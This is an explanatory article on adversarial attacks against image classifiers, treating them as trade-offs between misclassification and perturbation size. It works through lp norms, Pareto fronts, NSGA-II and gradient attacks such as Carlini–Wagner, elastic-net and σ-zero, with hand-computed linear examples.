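# Adversarial attacks as multi-objective and constrained optimisation: trading misclassification against perturbation size

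## Why an attack has more than one objective

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker changes some pixel values so that the classifier labels a picture of a cat "toaster", while a person still sees a cat. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in images. They also point to malware filters, which fail at their purpose if an attacker can disguise a malicious file with slight edits.

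The original input is x, the change to it (the perturbation) is δ, and the attacked input is x + δ. For a greyscale image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, and the values in x + δ must stay within that range. A perturbation is adversarial if the model misclassifies x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder.

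Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and learns by making queries, each of which is one evaluation of the model. In a transfer attack, a black-box attacker builds the perturbation on their own substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one.

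Causing an error is easy if the size of the change does not matter, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a toaster. The attacker therefore has a second aim, to keep the perturbation δ small, which conflicts with the first. "Small" can mean different things. Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which alters the entire picture in a way nobody can see. Other researchers have caused errors by changing a single pixel, sometimes drastically.

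### Four measures of size

The usual measures of size are the lp norms. The l0 norm counts the entries of δ that are not zero. The l1 norm adds up their absolute values, and l2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Here are two perturbations of a four-pixel greyscale image:

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
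| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sparse and even perturbations have the same l2 size. The sparse one leaves half the pixels unchanged but changes one pixel by 0.4, while the even one changes every pixel by at most 0.25. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is right, because none matches human perception perfectly. Less familiar values of p are also possible, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sets up the attack for any p from 1 upwards.

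Each pixel in a colour image has three entries, one per colour channel. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colours changes, so changing all three in one pixel has an l0 size of 1. Counting colour channels instead would give a size of 3.

Attacks that minimise only l0 can be easier to detect. In *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed that sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels, tend to change each of those pixels by a large amount. Their defence repaints isolated extreme pixels using their surroundings, then uses a neural network to compare the image before and after. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the detector caught 97.1% of the adversarial images from one well-known sparse attack and 99.7% of those from another. Repainting alone raised the classifier's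 accuracy on these images from 0% to 87.3% and 96.1%, respectively. An attacker therefore has a practical reason to consider l0 and l2 together.

### Four ways to state the problem

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write the attack as a problem with two objectives: minimise both a loss L, which is low when the model errs, and the norm of δ. Almost nobody solves it in that form. The four formulations in use look like this:

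| Formulation | Problem | What the attacker fixes beforehand | Result of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | minimise L(x + δ) + c·‖δ‖ | the weight c | one perturbation |
| Norm limit | minimise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the limit ε | one perturbation |
| Minimum norm | minimise ‖δ‖ subject to misclassification | the norm | one perturbation |
| Vector of objectives | minimise L(x + δ) and ‖δ‖ separately | the list of objectives | a set of perturbations |

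The weighted sum began as a workaround. According to Carlini and Wagner, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that produced a chosen label, but found that problem very hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum instead. They repeated this with different values of the weight, c, until they found the one that gave the closest adversarial image. They used the weight only to search for that image, not to represent the attacker's preferences.

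Cinà and colleagues sort the 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in their benchmark into two families, norm-limited and minimum-norm. Minimum-norm results are easy to convert into norm-limited ones. For example, to compare its minimum-norm l0 attack with norm-limited attacks, *σ-zero* (2024) discards every perturbation that changes more than the permitted number of entries.

A norm limit treats every perturbation within it as equally small. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that gradient methods therefore push many pixels to ±ε, which causes visible speckle. They keep the limit and add a penalty on the l∞ norm within it, so an attack can combine a constraint with a penalty.

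The vector formulation needs a way to compare candidates on several objectives. One solution dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose both perturbations from the earlier table are adversarial. If the objectives are l0 and l2, the sparse one dominates, because its l0 is 2 rather than 4 and both have an l2 of 0.5. If the objectives are l0 and l∞, neither dominates, because the sparse one has the smaller l0 and the other has the smaller l∞. The Pareto front is the set of objective values of all solutions that no other solution dominates. In *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (2018), Emmerich and Deutz explain that a decision-maker using weights or limits states a preference before the search, while one using a Pareto front chooses afterwards, with the trade-offs in view.

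Some attacks reduce more than one measure of perturbation size without computing a Pareto front. In *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise mainstream methods for considering only one of l0, l2 and l∞. Their attack first finds a perturbation with a small l2 norm, then scores each entry's contribution and sets the least useful entries to zero. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they report an l2 norm 8.1% lower, with 47% of the pixels unchanged. However, the attack finds only one good compromise per image, so the attacker does not learn what the alternatives were.

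### What a front can mean

Suppose an attack on a single image either succeeds or fails, and one norm measures the size of the perturbation. The Pareto front then has exactly two points: the zero perturbation, which fails, and the smallest adversarial perturbation. Anything between them in size also fails, so the zero perturbation dominates it, and the smallest adversarial perturbation dominates anything larger. A minimum-norm attack already finds the only useful point, so a multi-objective search is unnecessary.

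The attacker can get more points on the front by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with the model's confidence. Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, minimise both the probability of the correct class and the norm of δ. A larger perturbation can then lower that probability further. Much of this front is of little use to an attacker, because every point below the smallest adversarial perturbation is a failed attack. The points above it matter only if extra confidence in the wrong class is useful, as it was for Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence adversarial images for transfer attacks. Suzuki and colleagues deliberately included the unperturbed image in the starting population, noting that it would stay at the edge of the front throughout. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, also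 include a zero perturbation among their starting candidates.

An attack can also require misclassification and trade two norms against each other. Each point on an l0–l2 front is then a working attack, and the front shows how much smaller the total change can be if the attacker alters one more pixel. A front for a single image seems most clearly useful in this version.

Success can also be averaged over many images. Suppose that the smallest adversarial perturbations of five images have l2 sizes 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. A limit of 0.2 gives an attack success rate of 20%, 0.3 gives 40%, 0.5 gives 80% and 0.9 gives 100%. This front has four successful points, but one minimum-norm attack per image finds all of it. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) presents this as an advantage of minimum-norm attacks, since one run per image gives robustness at every perturbation size.

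The argument fails when all images must share a single δ. The individual minimum sizes then no longer determine the front, because a perturbation that fools the model on one image may not fool it on another. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) formulates this problem both as a two-objective search and as a constrained one. Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, drop the norm and instead trade off the success rate of a shared sequence of photo filters against the rate at which a defence detects it.

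Dai and colleagues found that averaged fronts can overturn a conclusion about transfer attacks. They used 1000 images and measured how visible the changes were with several image-quality scores. At the customary l∞ limit of 16/255, stronger attacks produced worse-looking images, suggesting that success and invisibility conflict. To trace the front, the researchers only had to run ordinary norm-limited attacks at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. When they compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks produced better-looking images by almost all the scores, because they could reach the same success rate with a tighter limit.

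### An l0–l2 front worked by hand

A linear classifier is simple enough that we can compute the whole front. Let the score depend on four inputs with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), and suppose the attacker must shift the score by 5 to reach the boundary between two classes, and by slightly more to cross it. A perturbation δ shifts the score by 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄.

If the attacker may change only a certain set of entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the shift at the l2 norm of those entries' weights times the l2 norm of δ. The smallest possible l2 size is therefore 5 divided by the norm of the weights in the set, and the attacker reaches it by making δ proportional to them. With k entries to change, the best set holds the k largest weights:

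| Entries changed | Best perturbation | Norm of the weights | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.25, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | √20 | 1.118 |
| 3 | (0.833, 0.417, 0.417, 0) | √24 | 1.021 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 5 | 1.0 |

No row dominates another, so all four are on the Pareto front. The quantity in the third column, the l2 norm of the k largest entries, has also been studied in statistics. *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm* (2012) shows that it is a norm, equal to l∞ when k is 1 and to the ordinary l2 norm when k includes every entry.

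The smallest perturbation under a single norm has a closed formula, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) takes from earlier work by Melachrinoudis. The shortest lp distance to the boundary is the required shift divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is the lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, this distance is 1.25 for l1, 1.0 for l2 and 5/9 (about 0.556) for l∞. The optimal l1 perturbation changes only one entry, the l2 perturbation changes each entry in proportion to its weight, and the l∞ perturbation changes every entry by 0.556. None of these is the two-entry or three-entry solution from the table.

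Real pixels have a limited range. If no entry may change by more than 1, changing one entry is no longer enough, because a change of 1 in the input with the largest weight shifts the score by only 4. The two-entry solution is still allowed, with its larger entry exactly at the limit, so the front now starts at k = 2.

Without such a limit, the front of a linear classifier is always convex, meaning that each additional entry reduces the l2 size by less than the one before. In the example the reductions are 0.132, 0.097 and 0.021. This holds in general because the sum of the k largest squared weights grows by smaller or equal amounts as k increases, here 16, 4, 4 and 1, so it is concave in k. The l2 size is 5 divided by the square root of that sum. One over a square root is a convex, decreasing function, and such a function of a concave quantity is convex.

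### What a weighted sum can miss

On a convex front, the attacker can reach every point by choosing weights. The weight on l0 sets the minimum reduction in l2 that justifies changing another entry. In the example, any weight between 0.097 and 0.132 selects the two-entry solution, because changing a second entry reduces l2 by more than the weight and changing a third reduces it by less. A weight between 0.021 and 0.097 selects three entries.

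In a made-up example, the front has three points with (l0, l2) values (1, 1.0), (2, 0.9) and (3, 0.2), none of which dominates another. An attacker who minimises l2 plus w times l0 prefers the middle point to the first only if w is at most 0.1, because changing a second pixel reduces l2 by 0.1. The attacker prefers the middle point to the last only if w is at least 0.7, because changing a third pixel reduces l2 by a further 0.7. No w meets both conditions, so no weighted sum returns the middle point. Emmerich and Deutz show more generally that minimising a sum with positive weights always gives a point on the front, but that where the front is not convex, some of its points cannot be found with any choice of weights.

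Limited pixel ranges can produce fronts like this even for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier has weights (5, 10, 10, 10) and the attacker must shift its output by 5 by brightening pixels. The first pixel is black and can rise by 1, while the other three are pale and can rise by only 0.17 each. A one-pixel attack must use the black pixel and has an l2 size of 1.0. Changing the black pixel and one pale pixel lowers the size to 0.682. With three changes, the attacker can leave the black pixel alone and raise each pale one by a sixth, for a size of 0.289. A weighted sum of pixel count and l2 size never selects the two-pixel attack, because the second pixel reduces the size by 0.318 and the third reduces it by more, 0.393.

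The choice of loss can also bend a front. In the earlier example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), without pixel limits, consider an attack that minimises the probability of the correct class plus a multiple of the l2 size, where the model turns its score into a probability with the usual S-shaped logistic function. The smallest adversarial change has size 1.0, but no multiple makes it the minimiser. The minimiser is either no change or a change of about 1.35 or more. With the raw score in place of the probability, the front is a straight line and this gap does not arise. Carlini and Wagner tested several loss functions and found that the choice could dramatically affect how well an attack worked.

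This does not in itself justify evolutionary search, because a limit on l0 recovers what the weights miss. Minimising l2 with at most two changed pixels, for example, returns (2, 0.9) from the made-up front. This is the epsilon-constraint method, and the norm-limited attack is one instance of it. The weighted Chebyshev method can also reach parts of a front that a weighted sum misses. It sets no limits, and minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point instead of a sum. According to Emmerich and Deutz, the limits in the epsilon-constraint method are hard to choose without knowing roughly where the front lies, and some solutions may be only weakly optimal, meaning that another is equally good on one objective and better on the other. The epsilon-constraint method also takes one run per limit. A multi-objective attack has to beat a series of constrained attacks that uses the same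 total number of queries.

### Ranking candidates: the feasibility rule and NSGA-II

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate perturbations, combine and randomly alter them, and retain the better ones. They suit black-box attacks because they don't need gradients. Choosing which candidates to retain requires a definition of "better", and when misclassification is a constraint, that definition must also apply to candidates that violate it.

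Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, use what is now a common answer, the feasibility rule. In a comparison of two candidates:

- if both meet the constraint, the one with the better objective value wins;
- if only one meets it, that one wins, whatever its objective value;
- if neither does, the one with the smaller violation wins.

In the linear example, a four-entry perturbation that crosses the boundary ranks above a one-entry perturbation that falls short by 0.1. Among failures, one that falls short by 0.1 ranks above one that falls short by 3. The rule never adds size and violation together, so no penalty weight needs tuning. With several objectives, dominance decides between two candidates that both meet the constraint. The unchanged image always stays on the front when confidence is an objective, but under this rule every successful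 attack ranks above it. The rule needs a measure of how badly a candidate fails. If the model returns only a label, the rule cannot distinguish between failures.

The same paper presents NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which many multi-objective attacks use. It starts with N random candidates. In each generation, it picks each parent by comparing two randomly drawn candidates and keeping the better one. It recombines and mutates the parents to make N offspring, pools parents and offspring into a group of 2N, and selects N survivors from that group.

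The algorithm starts with non-dominated sorting. It gives rank 1 to every candidate that no other candidate dominates, sets those aside, gives rank 2 to the non-dominated candidates among the rest, and so on. It then fills the next population rank by rank until a whole rank no longer fits.

For that last rank, it keeps the candidates with the largest crowding distance, which measures how isolated a candidate is on the front. For each objective, the algorithm takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours, divides it by the full range of that objective, and sums the results. The candidates at the two ends get an infinite distance, which protects them from removal.

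Suppose N is 3 and the pool holds six adversarial perturbations of the four-input classifier, with these (l0, l2) values: A (1, 1.25), B (2, 1.15), C (3, 1.05), D (4, 1.0), E (3, 1.2) and F (4, 1.1). B dominates E and C dominates F, so A, B, C and D have rank 1, which is one more than N. A and D stay because they are the ends of the front. B's neighbours are 2 apart in l0, out of a range of 3, and 0.20 apart in l2, out of a range of 0.25, which gives 0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47. The sum for C is 0.67 + 0.60 = 1.27. C is dropped because its part of the front is more crowded, even though nothing dominates it.

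Rank and then crowding distance also decide the contests between parents in the next generation. Parents compete with their offspring for survival, so a good candidate is not lost just because its offspring are worse. To handle a constraint, Deb and colleagues change only the definition of dominance, following the feasibility rule. Suzuki and colleagues apply the same three comparisons inside MOEA/D, an algorithm that splits a multi-objective problem into many single-objective ones.

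NSGA-II is attractive because one run returns a spread of solutions, whereas classical methods, according to Deb and colleagues, need a separate run for each. But that run can be long. Doan and colleagues used NSGA-II with three objectives to attack object detectors, models that locate and label the things in a picture. Their population of 101 ran for 100 generations, or roughly ten thousand evaluations of the model for one image. A gradient attack of the kind Dai and colleagues study takes ten steps on its substitute model, so even a sweep over dozens of perturbation limits would need far less computation, provided that the attacker has gradients.

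## Gradient attacks that use a penalty or a constraint

White-box attackers usually combine misclassification and perturbation size into a single objective, follow its gradient, and keep one perturbation per image, rather than searching for a Pareto front. Many of these attacks still pass through several useful compromises between the two goals, and others need only a few extra runs to map the trade-off.

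### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner begin with the minimum-norm problem for a targeted attack: find the smallest δ for which the model assigns x + δ to the chosen class. Gradient descent cannot use this constraint directly, because a predicted class jumps from one value to another instead of changing smoothly. They replace it with a function f that is zero when the attack succeeds and positive otherwise. Their preferred f uses the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. It takes the highest logit among the other classes, subtracts the target's logit, and sets any negative result to zero. The l2 attack then minimises

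‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

Szegedy and colleagues had put the weight on the size. Here c multiplies the loss, so a larger c gives more importance to misclassification.

Setting negative values of f to zero keeps a large c from pushing the perturbation past the boundary. For the linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), the attacker must shift the score by 5, and f is the part of that shift still missing. When c is below 0.4, the best perturbation has size 2.5c and falls short of the boundary. When c is 0.4 or more, it has size 1.0, the smallest that reaches the boundary, because going further would not reduce f.

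On a neural network, a large c does cause harm, because the first gradient steps follow whichever direction reduces f fastest, regardless of perturbation size, and lead to a poor solution. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search for the smallest c that gives a success. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. When they compared loss functions, they ran 20 search steps of 10,000 gradient iterations each. These 200,000 iterations per attack serve to find one point rather than to explore the trade-off.

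Of the seven versions of f tested, the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. Losses based on probabilities have the same S-shaped curve that caused the gap in the earlier logistic example. Such a loss is almost flat around the original image, so c must be enormous (a million on average for one of these losses) before descent moves. Once it moves, the slope steepens and the same c is far too large.

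A pixel count has no useful gradient, so the l0 version runs the l2 attack repeatedly, each time permanently restoring the pixel that contributed least to reducing f, until the attack fails. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 needed to change 13 pixels on average, against 58 for the better variant of an earlier greedy attack, which adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they needed to change 410 of roughly 89,000 pixels.

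This loop produces a series of successful attacks with fewer and fewer pixels, each with an l2 size the optimiser has tried to minimise. Carlini and Wagner keep only the last attack. Keeping them all would give an approximate l0–l2 front for the image with no further optimisation, although choosing different pixels might improve on any point of the front.

### Adding an l1 penalty

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, proposed the elastic-net attack, which keeps f and adds a third term:

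c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

Setting β = 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner attack. The l1 norm is a common substitute for the number of changed pixels because it is convex and tends to drive small entries of the perturbation to exactly zero.

The optimiser needed changing too. To keep pixels in range, Carlini and Wagner write each one as a tanh function of a new variable and optimise that variable. With this device, raising β from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST barely moved the average l1 size, from 22.46 to 22.27. Chen and colleagues instead take a gradient step on the other two terms and then compare each pixel with its original value. If the difference is at most β, the algorithm restores the original value; otherwise it moves the pixel closer by β. With β = 0.01, changes of 0.3, −0.05 and 0.004 become 0.29, −0.04 and 0. The same increase in β now had a large effect. These are averages for targeted attacks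 on MNIST, all with a success rate of 100%:

| β | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 |
| 0.00001 | 22.60 | 1.980 | 0.515 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 |

Varying the single weight β traces a rough l1–l2 front. Going from β = 0 to 0.001 lowers l1 by 23% and raises l2 by only 2.5%. The next step lowers l1 by 22% but raises l2 by 20%. The row for β = 0 cannot be exactly right, because that attack penalises only l2 and should have the smallest l2 in the table, yet the row for 0.0001 dominates it. Small differences here are therefore probably optimisation noise. As with any weighted sum, a sweep over β can also miss points where the front is not convex.

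A single run can also give different trade-offs between l1 and l2 size, depending on how the attack selects its output. From all the successful perturbations it finds during the run, it selects the one with either the smallest elastic-net penalty or the smallest l1 size. With β = 0.001 on MNIST, selecting by l1 size instead of the elastic-net penalty lowered the average l1 size from 17.40 to 14.11 and raised the average l2 size from 2.001 to 2.211.

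The increase in l2 was larger on ImageNet. Compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the elastic-net attack lowered l1 from 232 to 69 but more than doubled l2, from 0.705 to 1.563. The elastic-net attack also transferred better on MNIST to a network retrained on another network's class probabilities as a defence. Its success rate was nearly 99%, compared with nearly 88% for Carlini–Wagner, with each attack at its best confidence setting.

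### An l0 penalty inside an l∞ limit

Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, penalise l0 itself and add a limit on how much any entry may change, so that the few altered pixels do not stand out:

minimise f(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖₀ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

After each gradient step, the algorithm keeps an entry within the limit if its square exceeds 2λ/L, where 1/L is the step size, and otherwise sets it to 0. If 2λ/L is 0.0004, the threshold is 0.02, so a change of 0.03 stays at 0.03 and a change of 0.01 becomes 0. The elastic-net rule would also have shrunk the change of 0.03.

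A suitable penalty weight λ is hard to guess. A homotopy algorithm solves a series of problems with gradually smaller λ, starting each from the previous solution. Zhu and colleagues first look for the λ at which a single step barely begins to change the image, so the perturbation starts with almost no nonzero entries and gains more as λ falls.

Because the loss is not convex, a slight reduction in λ can suddenly cause many more entries to change. To limit this, the attack allows a stage that starts with r changed entries to keep only the r + v largest changes. If the changes are on average well below ε in size, the algorithm temporarily lowers v to a small integer, so it makes fuller use of the entries it has already changed before adding many more.

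Zhu and colleagues report that their targeted attacks change 42.91% fewer entries on CIFAR-10 and 75.03% fewer on ImageNet than the best earlier methods, with similar maximum changes and a 100% success rate. Their l0 penalty counts each colour channel of a pixel separately.

Each run finds a small number of entries to change for one chosen ε, which gives a single point on the trade-off. The decreasing values of λ do not trace a front, because every stage before the first success is a failed attack. Finding how the number of entries the attacker needs varies with the permitted change ε would take a new run for each value.

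### σ-zero

*σ-zero*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, removes the trade-off weight that earlier attacks had to search for or lower in stages. The attack is white-box and untargeted, and looks for the fewest changed entries. It minimises

L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where d is the number of entries and σ is 0.001. L is the lead of the correct class's logit over the highest other logit, plus 1. Once the model misclassifies the image, L is zero.

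The sum is a smooth approximation of l0. An unchanged entry contributes 0 and a strongly changed one contributes almost 1. For the four-pixel perturbations used earlier, (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) scores 1.98 instead of 2, and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) scores 3.94 instead of 4. A faint change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. Unlike the true count, the approximation has a gradient, which is strongest for changes of about 0.018 and nearly 300 times weaker at 0.3. Minimising the approximation therefore shrinks faint changes towards zero and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged.

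Because the approximate l0 divided by d is always below 1, adding 1 to L for failures means that every successful perturbation scores below 1 and every failure scores at least 1. This ranks successes ahead of failures, as the feasibility rule does, but with a single number. The added 1 does not affect the descent, because the algorithm treats its gradient as zero.

Each iteration has five steps:

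1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move δ against this gradient by a step size η, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set to zero every entry of δ whose absolute value is below a threshold τ.
4. If the result is adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η; if not, lower it by the same amount.
5. Save the result if it is adversarial and changes fewer entries than the best so far.

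The step size starts at 1 and falls gradually, and τ starts at 0.3. While the model still classifies the image correctly, the gradient of L usually dominates because the sparsity term is divided by d. Once the attack succeeds, L is flat, so the gradient comes only from the sparsity term. Step 1 scales this small gradient up to full size, and the updates then reduce only the sparsity term.

Steps 3 and 4 form the adaptive projection. While the attack succeeds, τ rises and removes more entries. If this removes too many and the attack fails, τ falls and the loss can restore some. The search thus moves back and forth across the decision boundary, prioritising a smaller perturbation while the attack succeeds and misclassification when it fails.

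The projection was essential for keeping the number of changed entries small. On two CIFAR-10 models, the full attack changed a median of 32 and 20 of the 3,072 entries. Without the projection, it changed more than 3,000 on both. The smooth approximation made many changes tiny but did not remove them.

The main experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and gave each attack up to 1,000 iterations. For σ-zero, that means up to 2,000 queries if backward passes are counted. The table gives the median number of changed entries for four of the models. FMN is a fast minimum-norm attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that already fools the model and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

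| Model | σ-zero | Brendel–Bethge | FMN | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l2 and l∞ attacks | 11 | 16 | 26 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 | 800 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 460 |
| ImageNet, trained against l∞ attacks | 23 | 31 | 58 | 572 |

These counts treat colour channels separately, so 11 entries could lie in as few as four pixels. As the last column shows, a small l1 norm does not reliably mean that few entries changed. Brendel–Bethge comes close to σ-zero on the second model but is much slower. On the ordinary ResNet-18, it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero and 0.7 for FMN.

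With at most 24 changed entries, σ-zero succeeded on 76.5% of images for the first model in the table, compared with 66.0% for Brendel–Bethge and 48.9% for FMN. These rates include images that the model already misclassified, which need no change. σ-zero also did better in 17 of 18 comparisons with attacks that use a fixed pixel budget.

σ-zero returns one perturbation per image. Its threshold sets the smallest changes to zero, and its objective does not penalise large changes to the remaining entries. An attacker who also wants a small l2 norm could save every successful perturbation that no other dominates, but the search would still not minimise l2. It would probably work better to run the Carlini–Wagner attack on only the entries that σ-zero selects, once for each number of entries.

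### A primal-dual penalty, compared at equal success

The transfer attack of Dai and colleagues combines a penalty λ‖δ‖∞ with an l∞ limit on δ. Ordinary gradient descent handles such a penalty poorly because the penalty acts only on the largest entry of δ. Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that descent can oscillate, reducing one entry while another grows.

Dai and colleagues get around this by rewriting the penalty. λ‖δ‖∞ equals the largest possible value of Σ δᵢzᵢ over all vectors z whose l1 norm is at most λ. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and λ = 1, the best z is (0, 0, −1, 0), which gives 0.4. The attack keeps a running estimate v of this vector and alternates two updates:

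- It moves δ in the direction that an existing transfer attack proposes, minus v, and clips the result to the limit and the valid pixel range.
- It adds a multiple of an extrapolated δ to v, and projects v back to an l1 norm of at most λ.

When an entry stays large, v accumulates a correction that pushes it back down. The method needs no extra network and can be added to many existing attacks.

The researchers wrapped seven attacks at a limit of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 as the substitute model. Each attack's success rate changed by less than two percentage points, while LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference, fell by 17% on average. For MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum, success rose from 42.9% to 44.2% and LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198. The signal-to-noise ratio also improved by 2.56 decibels, which corresponds to a perturbation about a quarter smaller in l2 norm. The success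 rates are averages over seven target models and the substitute, so they do not measure transfer alone.

At equal success rates, MI-FGSM did better with the wrapper than without it at every limit tested, and four other attacks did better at most limits, so the wrapper does more than tighten the limit.

With a vision transformer as the substitute, the researchers compared attacks at a success rate of about 63%. LPIPS was 0.042 for the wrapped version of OPS, a strong attack, and 0.156 for the best of three attacks designed for stealth. Most of that gap probably comes from OPS itself, which can reach 63% success with a much tighter limit. At a fixed limit, wrapping reduced LPIPS by only 7% on average with this substitute.

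There is also reason for caution about the penalty, because Dai and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack, which gave the wrapped versions an extra setting to tune. The penalty also generally failed to reduce the norm it penalises, since attacks usually reached the full ε with or without it. Dai and colleagues suggest that fewer entries of the perturbation sit at the limit when the penalty is used, which would explain the better image quality. Replacing the l∞ penalty with an l2 penalty gave slightly higher success for MI-FGSM, 44.6%, but a worse LPIPS of 0.258.

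Each run of the attack gives one perturbation per image, so tracing the Pareto front requires repeating the attack at different values of the limit ε. Varying the penalty weight λ at a fixed ε gives a second curve. For MI-FGSM, this compared favourably with lowering ε in the attack without the penalty.

### Norms between l1 and l2

Changing the norm itself also adjusts the balance. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 in attacks on nine networks across four image datasets, with and without adversarial training (training on attacked images as a defence).

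Numerical limits on perturbation size aren't comparable across norms, so for every network, dataset and p, the researchers chose the limit that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal value. Like Dai and colleagues, they compared perturbations at equal effectiveness.

They measured sparsity by how unequally the change is spread over the entries, since they consider tiny changes harmless. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is

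(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

for N entries. It gives 0.6 for (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) and 0 for four equal changes. For smoothness, they compared each perturbation with blurred or locally averaged versions of itself, on the grounds that blurring alters a smooth pattern less.

Smoothness increased with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To choose a compromise, Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure from 0 to 1 and picked the p whose worst score was highest, much as the weighted Chebyshev method would. The best values of p were around 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. Adversarial training made the best values more variable, and for one transformer the average rose from 1.3 to 1.7.

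Surprisingly, sparsity does not peak at p = 1. This may be partly because the experiments used one attack at p = 1 and another for all larger values. Results changed noticeably between p = 1 and p = 1.01, although the two norms are nearly identical.

A sweep over p does not trace an l0–l2 front either. In the linear example with weights (4, 2, 2, 1), the best perturbation for p = 1.5 is about (0.99, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06), which changes all four entries and has an l2 size of 1.049. The three-entry solution from the earlier table dominates it, since it changes fewer entries and has a smaller l2 size of 1.021. In this example every p above 1 changes all four entries, however slightly, so a sweep shows how evenly the attack spreads its changes but not how few entries it could change.

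### MOS-Attack: several losses, one limit

In *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the multiple objectives are eight loss functions, all substitutes for misclassification. The attack fixes an l∞ limit on perturbation size instead of treating size as an objective. Different losses can succeed on different images, and the researchers wanted one attack to benefit from all of them.

The attack optimises a set of K perturbations together. For each of the eight losses, it takes the highest value that any perturbation achieves, then maximises the lowest of these eight values. Smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum make gradient ascent possible. A set of five perturbations can cover eight losses because one perturbation may do well on several.

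Guo and colleagues tested 17 models with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A natural baseline is to run eight separate attacks, one per loss, and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. MOS-Attack with five perturbations had a higher success rate than this baseline on 10 models and a lower one on 7, and the difference was never more than 0.2 percentage points. The joint search saved some computation but found hardly any additional weaknesses.

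The losses did not conflict much. About 61% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 58% on ImageNet scored well on all eight losses. On each CIFAR-10 model, a single perturbation came within 0.8 percentage points of the success rate from 40 separate runs. The choice of losses mattered more. On one large CIFAR-10 model, three losses selected from the analysis reached a success rate of 33.6%, compared with 31.5% for three standard losses.

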